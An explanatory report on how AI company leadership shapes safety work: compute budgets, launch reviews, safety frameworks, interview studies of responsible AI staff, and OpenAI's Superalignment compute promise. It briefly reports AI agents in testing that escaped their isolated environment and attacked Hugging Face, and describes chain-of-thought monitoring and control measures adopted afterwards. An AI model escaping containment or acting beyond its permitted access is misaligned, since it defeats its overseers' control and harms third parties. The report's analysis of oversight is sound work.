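# How company leadership limits the safety work and AI capabilities that technical staff pursue

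## How decisions at an AI company reach its researchers

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models. Their technical staff, the researchers and engineers who build, test and study the models, also propose ways to make them safer, such as filtering dangerous requests or testing for a few more weeks before a release. Whether a proposal goes ahead depends on the company's leadership, the executives and board members who can approve, fund, delay or stop technical work. They control most of what a proposal needs, including compute, the processor time used to train, run and study models.

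Much of this safety work is alignment research, which aims to make a model act as its developers and users intend. Some of it also improves the product, so nobody has much reason to refuse it. The rest carries an alignment tax, which is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer.

### One measure, from proposal to release

One example is the monitoring of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A second model reads what the agent does and flags anything that looks wrong. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model generates before its answer.

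In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but it has acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident" (quoted in a September report by Not For Private Gain, 2026, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring). Staff had built the monitors and the company had publicly argued for monitoring its internal systems, but the riskiest work went ahead without them.

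On 18 August OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and required it for advanced models that can use external tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, classifiers (models that sort activity into suspicious and harmless) pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the agent's tool use, reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims for an alert within 30 minutes. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra compute at about 20%, a figure unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised its alignment researchers in 2023. If the figure means 20 processor hours of monitoring for every 100 hours of model work, monitoring uses a sixth of the developer's total capacity.

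No researcher can commit a sixth of a company's processors to a safety monitor. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, sets out who can. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, responsible for resourcing safeguards. A request may never reach either of them, because a research manager who wants the processors for a training run can leave the monitor out of the plan.

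If the monitor is kept and the model is capable enough to need safeguards, staff describe the monitor and the evidence that it works in a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend others. The chief executive or a designate then decides, and can release the model even if the group objects that a monitor is missing. The board can reverse the decision.

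### The levers

Leadership can use its control of compute to advance safety work or to hold it back. After the July incident, OpenAI's leadership used it in favour of safety by making staff bring their training runs up to the new requirements before proceeding. However long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", said Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI also said that it was giving more compute to the study of how its systems reason and act, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. When leadership uses compute against a safety project, the effect is harder to see, because the project stays on the list while its jobs wait in the queue behind a product launch.

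Headcount decisions have a similar effect and are slower to reverse, because a team that loses its specialists takes months to rebuild. Overseers can also be short of staff. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the OpenAI nonprofit, whose board committee oversees the company's safety decisions, has any staff dedicated to that oversight. The committee consists of part-time directors, so it depends heavily on what the company's employees choose to bring it.

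Leadership can also change what researchers work on, without refusing any particular project, by moving a team under a different manager or spreading its members over product groups. Outsiders can struggle to establish whether such a reorganisation happened. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. An update to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Both accounts could be partly right if the team kept its name but some of its people or duties moved elsewhere.

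Launch review is the set of checks and sign-offs that a model or feature passes before release. A researcher's finding has the most influence at this stage, because a researcher who reports the same finding a week after release is asking the company to withdraw something that customers already use.

Companies also control what their researchers may tell outsiders, through publication review. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its safety disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows redactions of, for instance, training methods and the organisations it works with. These reasons are defensible, since a full account of a weakness can help an attacker. But publishing a result is also one of the few ways researchers can press for a measure their company has declined, because rivals, regulators and customers can then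 ask for it.

Customer contracts limit technical choices. Once a company has promised a customer certain uses of a model, adding a safeguard that blocks those uses requires renegotiating the contract. Contracts can also include safeguards. OpenAI lists identity checks, rate limits and customer-specific usage policies among the protections it might apply. It is often unclear whether safety overseers see such contracts. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to reveal whether its board committee had any input into the company's contract with the Pentagon.

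Confidentiality rules and the power of dismissal matter most to staff who have lost an argument inside the company and are thinking of continuing it elsewhere. The companies have put some limits on their own power here. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about its implementation, and can ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set up a channel for staff to report noncompliance anonymously. These channels suit staff who have seen a rule broken, but a budget decision that takes compute away from a researcher's monitor may not break any rule.

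### Who recommends, who decides, who can reverse

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk, so the group already considers disruption before an executive sees the case. The chief executive or designate can reject a recommendation or decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, urges OpenAI to end this arrangement. The arrangement has the advantage that one identifiable person answers for the decision and can stop a model without waiting for a committee. The objection is that the person responsible for the company's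 revenue can also approve a model that its own experts think is unready.

The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above OpenAI's chief executive and can review decisions and demand reports. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the nonprofit's board, and agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware let it require safety measures, up to halting a release. The best evidence that it has used its powers is sworn testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, in the Musk v. Altman trial. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay, that its requests for information had in effect delayed other models, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes him, welcomes this but says the public does not know when or why the committee stepped in. It adds that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter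 also sits on the board of the company that the nonprofit oversees.

Anthropic says the governance commitments in version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, are similar to those in the previous policy. Under that previous policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy, together made the final decision on whether a model had reached a dangerous threshold and whether to deploy it. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects directors, before going ahead, but neither body had a vote on the individual release.

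The standard that the decision has to meet has changed more. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. The February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy also replaced an earlier pledge to pause when mitigations were inadequate, as GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic publishes goals for its safety work in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and calls them "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade itself on them in public. The public goals still have some value for researchers inside the company, because leadership has to explain any that it misses.

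At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a committee decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) described the procedure in general terms. Staff prepare a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have reduced a severe risk to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. Google's latest responsibility report (Google, 2026) identifies that body as the laboratory's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Alphabet, its parent company. It is harder to establish than at OpenAI who could overturn the forum's decisions, and on what grounds. According to an independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the governance section that the laboratory added in April 2026 is thin, and the framework still relies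 on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

### When a rival releases something dangerous

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI itself decides whether the first condition is met, and the last is easy to meet when the other developer has hardly any safeguards.

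In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version in the next three months. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared that the company's model Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest capability level, and linked to the April 2025 edition of the framework. Later that month Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not having updated the text, which OpenAI had expected to do before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new edition between 7 October and 9 November. The clause on rivals therefore still appears to be in force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 written to comply with Californian and European law, contains no such clause, but it refers readers to the older framework for decision rights.

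The other two companies also take rivals into account. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the models already on the market among the factors for deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that if other models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Anthropic, considering development as a whole, argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This reasoning may well be sound for a single company, but several companies can use it at once, each citing the others. A researcher who proposes a costly safeguard then has to answer for the conduct of firms where she has no influence.

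### Too costly or too weak

An invented example illustrates the alignment tax. A chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 100 of them seek help with something seriously dangerous. Staff build a filter that stops 90 of the 100, but it also mistakenly refuses 1% of the harmless requests, about 10,000 a day. Each mistaken refusal deters the user from making two more requests. The filter reduces dangerous help by 90%, but the company loses about 30,000 requests a day, or 3% of the product's use, and pays for the compute to run the filter.

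An executive who rejects the filter may be protecting the 3%. But suppose attackers learn to reword their requests, so that the filter now stops only 30 of the 100. The tax stays the same, but the number of harmless requests refused for each dangerous one stopped rises from about 111 to about 333. The executive can now truthfully object that the filter does not work very well, and rejecting it still saves the company the 3%. Better engineering may also remove an objection that looked purely commercial, since the tax falls to 1.5% if staff halve the rate of mistaken refusals.

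This difficulty arises in every dispute over an overruled option, meaning a technical measure that staff built or proposed and that leadership declined, delayed, cut or reversed. Leadership can refuse an option because it costs the business too much or because it is technically weak, and technical weakness usually makes the cost harder to justify. The frameworks do little to separate the two grounds. Google DeepMind wants safeguards proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's framework mostly does not state how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, which leaves the decision-maker to define "good enough". For this reason, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes the framework as not much of a commitment.

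OpenAI maintains that reducing risk generally does not require making a model less capable, and that is probably right for many safeguards. But safeguards can still require extra time or compute. In August 2026, OpenAI temporarily slowed its testing when it introduced stricter controls after the Hugging Face attack, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Some evidence helps to show whether leadership refused a measure on technical grounds, such as whether it had the measure tested first and what the test found. A technical reason is easier to believe if the executive who names a defect then pays for staff to repair it, rather than ending the project. It is harder to believe if the company tolerates the same error rate in features that bring in money. Researchers have biases too, since people tend to overrate what they have built and few researchers see the revenue figures. Claims about whether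 a measure was ready therefore need as much checking when they come from engineers as when they come from executives.

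## What studies of ethics and safety staff have found

Many technology companies have a responsible AI team that reviews products for harms such as bias, misinformation or danger to users. Other employees volunteer to do similar work alongside their ordinary jobs. Neither group usually decides what the company releases, so their accounts can show where proposals fail to reach the people who could approve them.

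Five academic studies have collected such accounts, from 115 interviews in total. Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked practitioners which company structures helped or hindered them (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Ali, Christin and colleagues looked at why ethics work so often leaves products unchanged (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023). Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer traced ethics work from internal procedures to product decisions (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024), while Wang, Datta and Dickerson focused on what had persuaded companies to spend more on it (*Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, 2024). Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu studied how employees win their colleagues over (*RAI Advocacy*, 2025).

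| Study | Interviews | Who took part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Practitioners at 19 organisations, in late 2019 |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies; four people worked in machine learning without an ethics role |
| Ahlawat and colleagues | 26 | US-based ethics professionals from eight technology companies, February to July 2023 |
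| Wang and colleagues | 16 | People from 13 companies who knew how their employer set priorities, July to September 2023 |
| Duran and colleagues | 22 | Self-described advocates of responsible AI, 16 of them at one large company |

Ali and colleagues also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars in 2022, where they learned how the industry presents its ethics work. They did not sit in on product meetings, so their account of what happens inside the companies comes from the interviews.

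### Policies with little effect

Ali and colleagues base their argument on decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice or results. In their example, a school principal can introduce a policy to improve teaching but is seldom in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. An AI company might likewise promise to test its products for bias and never run the tests. Or staff might run the tests and write up the results, but the company releases the product unchanged. Sociologists call this second case means-ends decoupling, because people follow the policy but it barely affects the outcome.

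Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to means-ends decoupling, in which a company follows a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. The results of ethics work are hard to measure, and much of the demand for it comes from people outside the companies, whose main business is releasing products. A company under public scrutiny also looks worse if it ignores its policy than if it follows it ineffectively.

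In the study by Ali and colleagues, leadership creates the ethics team without giving it much authority. Participants wanted mandatory reviews early in development, the power to require changes before a launch, and time and people for jobs such as relabelling data. They mostly had none of these, so they had to rely on persuasion. One participant, given the pseudonym Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results to it. Another, Ayesha, needed engineers' help but had to be careful not to message them too often.

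One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team with its own product managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members went around the company looking for products to work on.

Ali and colleagues find that corporate ethics teams do sometimes change a product through persuasion, so they consider the common criticism that these teams are "ethics washing", a show for the public, too simple. They object instead that the results depend on who happens to care, so one product team fixes a problem and the next ignores it. An outsider who hears about a few real successes therefore learns little about whether the policy works in general.

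### Launch dates

Most of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found their coworkers agreeable but short of time. Leadership set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the schedule. A recommendation that threatened the date was hard to get adopted, whatever its merits. Product teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, for example after training the model, when the reviewer could suggest a quick fix or a delay but not a different design. Several participants said the best solution was sometimes to leave AI out of the feature altogether, which is hard to recommend to a team that is about to ship it.

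Companies with formal procedures had the same difficulty. One applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about joining the work on a major launch with three months to go and being instructed, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's employer had well-defined ethics guidelines and a launch review, but apparently nobody in that review could change the launch date.

Product teams in this study planned two weeks to three months ahead, while ethics teams wanted to plan much further ahead. A fairer dataset that took six months to build, for example, would never fit into a three-month plan, so the product team could put it off every quarter without anyone refusing it.

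After their interviews, Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto over an AI system that no other consideration could override. This would let employees stop a launch even when the date was otherwise fixed, but it would also let one mistaken person block a harmless product.

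Some ethics workers do not want this much power. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants thought their job was to supply good analysis and that product managers should make the decision. One was frustrated at how often teams compromised on ethics to move faster, yet still called this "the right way for it to be done", because a model also has to be useful and affordable. Some may simply have adapted to having no authority, but the argument is reasonable, since someone has to weigh a safeguard against everything else that users want.

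### Harms that are hard to measure

Companies often base decisions on a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge teams by how much they improve them. James, a participant in Ali and colleagues' study, had interned at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team wanted to slow down some features to prevent harm, but it first had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the features alone than by slowing them down. James saw no evidence that strong during his internship.

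A hypothetical example shows why the standard is so hard to meet. A company runs a two-week A/B test of a slowed-down version of a feature and finds that it gets 2% less use than the original. The test measures that loss but not the harms the slower version prevented, many of which would have happened away from the platform and some to people who never used it. An executive who looks only at measured effects will reject this change and later ones like it.

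Ahlawat and colleagues add that even when a product team accepts a change, the ethics team struggles to show what harm it prevented, and so to justify its budget.

Better metrics help less than one might expect. Participants in Ali and colleagues' study said that engineers who received tools for checking fairness asked them for a pass mark, such as 80% or 85%, which neither the law nor research could supply. Most of the practitioners in Rakova and colleagues' study complained that they lacked adequate metrics, though some worried more about misleading ones. One participant in Ahlawat and colleagues' study had worked on a team that got a fairness metric into the company's standard testing platform, but found that getting people to act on it was a separate problem. Staff in that study generally had far more control over finding and measuring problems, which rarely threatens a launch, than over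 fixing them.

Leadership has a fair point, since some predicted harms never happen and a company that acted on every warning would release very little. But product teams also made claims without evidence. Many assumed that a fairness measure would make their model less accurate. Dave heard this worry often but did not find that accuracy fell in practice, though his is only one account. A company could settle the question for a particular product by testing the measure.

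### Lost knowledge and personal risk

Frequent reorganisations disrupt this work further. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not get the institutional knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects. Ethics workers who depend on personal relationships lose them when the company reshuffles its teams. Ali and colleagues link frequent reorganisations to Agile development, a way of building software through small tasks, fast releases and frequent changes of direction. Reorganisations were stressful for product teams too, so they do not necessarily reflect hostility to ethics work. The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner than for the rest, because several participants mentioned reorganisations but the detailed account comes from an intern.

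Layoffs do more lasting damage. Several of Ahlawat and colleagues' participants lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. One described a company that laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked the participant to continue some of the work as a volunteer. Wang and colleagues heard that responsible AI work tends to grow and shrink with the economy, and that many companies have only one such team. So an ethics specialist with a bad manager may have to leave the company, taking what she knows with her, while an engineer can often transfer to another team.

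Finally, Ali and colleagues argue that the risk falls on whoever objects. Managers promote people for launches and metrics, so an employee who delays a launch can damage her career. Dave, one of the participants, had started the ethics work at a previous employer. He left because he expected to be the one who discovered a serious problem just before or after a launch, and would then have to become a whistleblower with no protection. Many participants thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. They mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020.

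Volunteers are in an even weaker position. In Rakova and colleagues' sample, 11 of the 26 people did their responsible AI work outside their official jobs, and some of these volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. In the study by Duran and colleagues, 14 of the 22 advocates had no such duty in their job descriptions. The two proportions are not evidence of a trend, because Duran and colleagues deliberately included volunteers.

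Duran and colleagues draw on earlier research into the "moral-mum effect", people's reluctance to raise moral objections at work. The effect is stronger among low-status employees, and ethics specialists often have low status. If that is right, executives may hear few objections even when their staff have many, and may take the silence as a sign that launches are going well.

### Arguments that get through

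Wang and colleagues asked their participants what had worked. They named outside pressure, regulation, the way a company is funded, its commercial success, its culture and the ease of making a change. All of them mentioned the fear of bad publicity. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to use in meetings, and one said that nothing had been more effective. Rakova and colleagues heard that practitioners had used the same tactic in 2019, asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

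Fear of publicity can also lead companies to hide their responsible AI work. One of Wang and colleagues' participants worked for a company that did such work but would not discuss it in public or do anything visible, in case critics found fault with it. Regulation gets executives' attention through fines, but it may also stop staff from collecting the data on race or sex that they need to measure discrimination. Companies also worry about lawsuits they would probably win, because the other side could obtain embarrassing internal documents. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody measure the harm.

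Ahlawat and colleagues call the overall result "minimum viable ethics", a play on the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release. Ethics staff in their study succeeded when they could present a problem as a legal requirement, a product defect or a press crisis. One participant in Ali and colleagues' study avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

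This works less well for problems that affect few people. Suppose a speech recognition system gets 5% of words wrong for most users but 20% for speakers of a dialect, who make up 0.5% of users. The average error rate is 5.075%. Fixing the dialect problem completely would lower it to 5%, which nobody looking at overall quality would notice. If no law covers the case and no journalist has written about it, the ethics team has no other argument that the company usually accepts.

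Ethics staff fared better at some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study. They began with a voluntary review and went from team to team asking people to take part, and leadership later made it compulsory. Product teams then had to submit risk assessments and test results at several stages, and ethics staff could demand essential changes before a release and leave slower ones for later. Some senior leaders read the documents closely enough to point out results that looked cherry-picked. Only a small minority of Ali and colleagues' participants described anything so formal. Companies may have improved between the two studies, or the researchers may have reached different companies.

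Individual executives also matter. Wang and colleagues heard of a chief executive who came back inspired from an academic conference on fairness in AI. They also heard that some executives hold back to avoid setting a precedent that others will expect them to follow. This worry is understandable, and it affects good measures most, because people would want those repeated.

Duran and colleagues sorted the methods of persuasion described in their interviews into 14 strategies. Advocates share examples, use numbers, tie responsible AI to business goals and present it as something coworkers already do. They choose a strategy to fit the obstacle, such as a coworker who has never heard of responsible AI or one who doesn't see how it relates to his product. Many advocates found this work draining. Duran and colleagues hope that companies will eventually make responsible AI so routine that nobody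 has to advocate for it.

Skilled advocates also learn what not to ask for. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said of the responsible AI team: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel." The participant regretted that this ruled out radical changes but thought a team that demanded them would be ignored. Many burdensome safeguards are probably never proposed, so there is no executive refusal for an outsider to find.

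### What safety researchers publish

The staff in these interviews mostly work on finished or nearly finished products. Alignment and safety researchers at the main AI developers work more on new methods, and their publications give some idea of which methods their employers support. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) classifies 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, assigning each to the approach that fits it best.

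| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enhancing human feedback | Help people judge and correct a model's output during training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
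| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts by models to gain resources or influence | 3 |
| Honest AI | Make models report accurately what they have learned and how they reason | 3 |
| Safety by design | Build systems on different principles that offer stronger guarantees | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 |
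| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Prevent harm even if a model works against its developer | 0 |

The top four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers. To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues asked how each approach affects a company's reputation, its position under regulation and the usefulness of its products. Enhancing human feedback does well on all three. Its best-known technique, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety method but also made chatbots much more helpful, so the alignment tax was low or even negative. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to be less interested in the category's speculative methods, such as debate, which needs years of work before it brings benefits. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges between them.

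They single out three neglected approaches for which they do not expect companies' incentives to improve much:

- Model organisms of misalignment can produce alarming headlines and give regulators evidence of danger. They also create a legal risk, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if it demonstrably knew how its product could go wrong.
- Multi-agent safety suffers from unclear blame. If two companies' systems cause an accident together, neither company may pay the full price, so neither has a strong reason to prevent it.
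- Safety by design would mean moving away from deep learning, the method behind all the leading models, when nobody has a well-researched alternative.

Incentives do not fully explain which safety research companies pursue. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and its researchers pioneered model organisms even though the approach offers the company little commercial benefit. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing the risks of AI was an important aim for all three developers when they began. They left leaders' values out of the analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research topics. This was sensible, but their forecasts could be wrong where a leader cares strongly about a particular approach.

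Delaney and colleagues expected modest growth in research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. Control has clearly become more common in practice. In a typical control method, a weaker, trusted model checks the work of a stronger one. OpenAI required monitoring much like this after the Hugging Face attack, which fits the interviewees' experience that companies tend to act after something has gone wrong.

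The paper counts are incomplete. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, where they looked for certain words in titles and for first authors who worked at one of the three companies. An error in their code made them miss some relevant papers, and they issued a corrected version in September 2024. Even the corrected search left out DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, so the company was doing some relevant work on multi-agent safety even though the table shows zero papers.

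Unpublished research is a bigger problem. A company may keep a safety method to itself because the method also makes models more capable and would help competitors. It may also fear that attackers or foreign governments would learn from a paper. Sometimes researchers do not want to spend weeks writing one. Delaney and colleagues suspect that robustness research, which attackers could use, often stays secret, while interpretability research is fairly safe to publish.

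The real publication rates are unknown, but a hypothetical example shows how much they could matter. If companies published one in four of their robustness projects and three in four of their interpretability projects, the 10 robustness papers would come from 40 projects and the 19 interpretability papers from about 25, reversing the ranking.

A missing paper is therefore weak evidence that leadership rejected the work. Researchers may never have proposed it, may have proposed it and failed to get the compute, or may have finished it and had the paper held back in publication review. Leadership turned something down in only some of these cases, but the number of published papers is the same in all of them.

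### Who agreed to talk

The interview studies have a similar limitation, because researchers can only interview people who are willing and free to speak. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and obtained 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements, advice from their company's lawyers or worries about privacy, and others gave no reason. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. People with a grievance may be more willing to take part, but contracts may prevent those with the most serious stories from doing so.

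Duran and colleagues could gain trust more easily because two of them worked at the same company as 16 of their participants. They then interviewed six advocates from other organisations and heard very similar concerns, which makes it less likely that the problems are specific to one unusual employer. But all 22 participants described themselves as advocates of responsible AI, and the study did not include colleagues who had found the advocates mistaken or impractical.

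The participants also mostly worked on fairness and related harms, often at companies that do not build the most capable models. Wang and colleagues' sample, for example, included people from banking, healthcare and entertainment. Pressure to launch is probably at least as strong at OpenAI or Google. Measurement may be somewhat easier there, because a safety framework can tie the results of dangerous-capability tests to specific consequences. But Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to design tests that their own models will pass.

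Few of the people interviewed had the power to make final decisions. Four of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants were managers or executives. Many of the ethics professionals who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. When such participants say that leadership put the launch first, they may well be right, but they are often inferring this from the outcome.

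Ali and colleagues interviewed one director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because each product team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company.

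## OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment research

Few of the ethics workers in the interview studies had a budget or a senior executive's support, but OpenAI's Superalignment team seemed to have both. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced the team in July 2023 in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem the team was trying to solve.

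Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist and a board member, and Leike was its head of alignment. Leike said at the time that 20% "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one. In May 2024 both men left and OpenAI disbanded the team.

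### A plan that needed processors

The team worked on aligning superintelligence, hypothetical AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's alignment methods relied on people to judge a model's answers, which stops working once the model does things people can't check. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person. The team would then run this system on vast amounts of compute to help align more capable systems.

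Relying on such a system would be dangerous unless it was itself aligned, which is why much of the plan concerned training and testing it. Other AI systems would help people judge work too hard for them to judge alone. The researchers also wanted to know how a model trained on tasks people can supervise would behave on tasks they can't. They would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their methods caught the worst cases.

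This alignment research involves training and running models, often large ones. Suppose researchers want to know whether a method keeps working as models grow, so they test it at four sizes, each needing ten times as much compute as the one before. The tests use 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute, so the largest takes about 90% of the total. A team that gets a tenth of the compute it asked for can run the three smaller tests and publish a paper, but it won't find out whether the method works on the largest model.

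Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that the Superalignment team published experiments in December 2023 in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But one of his sources said that a lack of compute had held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

### What 20% could mean

The same source told Kahn that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year at first and most of it in the fourth year.

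To compare these readings, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 provides 100 units a year, and that the company's total then doubles each year to 200, 400 and 800 units. Because the promise covered compute secured "to date", the amount for alignment is still based on the original 100 units. The table gives that amount for each year, with its share of the company's total in brackets.

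| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% each year | 20 (20%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (5%) | 20 (2.5%) | 80 (5.3%) |
| 5% a year | 5 (5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 5 (0.6%) | 20 (1.3%) |
| 1% a year, then the rest | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.25%) | 17 (2.1%) | 20 (1.3%) |

Even if alignment research received 20% of the originally secured compute every year, its share of OpenAI's total would fall to 2.5% by the fourth year. Many readers of the news probably expected more. The South China Morning Post, for example, described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", without the words "to date". In this example, 20% of all the compute over the four years would be 300 units, or 15 times the total from using 5% of the original compute each year.

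How the promise is read also determines how soon anyone could tell that OpenAI had broken it. When the team ended after ten months, OpenAI would have owed about 17 units at 20% a year, about 4 units at 5% a year, and less than 1 unit if most of the compute was due in the fourth year. All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. That is strong evidence of a broken promise if OpenAI meant 20% each year, but much weaker evidence if it meant one of the slower schedules, because 20% would not yet have been due.

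OpenAI could also choose, to some extent, which teams received the compute. It had promised the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count. But the announcement described the new team's work as an addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safe, so OpenAI could not easily justify counting routine safety tests of the next ChatGPT towards the 20%.

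Leadership could have prevented most of this confusion by publishing a schedule and a definition. Sutskever and Leike share some of the blame because they wrote the announcement.

### The refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team got far less, from the ordinary compute budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but leadership routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

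A quarterly budget is a poor way to keep a four-year promise because research that might produce results years later has to compete again every three months with products that can bring in money now.

Kahn reports no reason for the refusals, so it is unclear whether the executives thought the proposed experiments were weak or wanted the processors for something else. Whatever the reason, if other teams were already using all the available compute, giving 20% of it to alignment would have cut their compute by a fifth on average.

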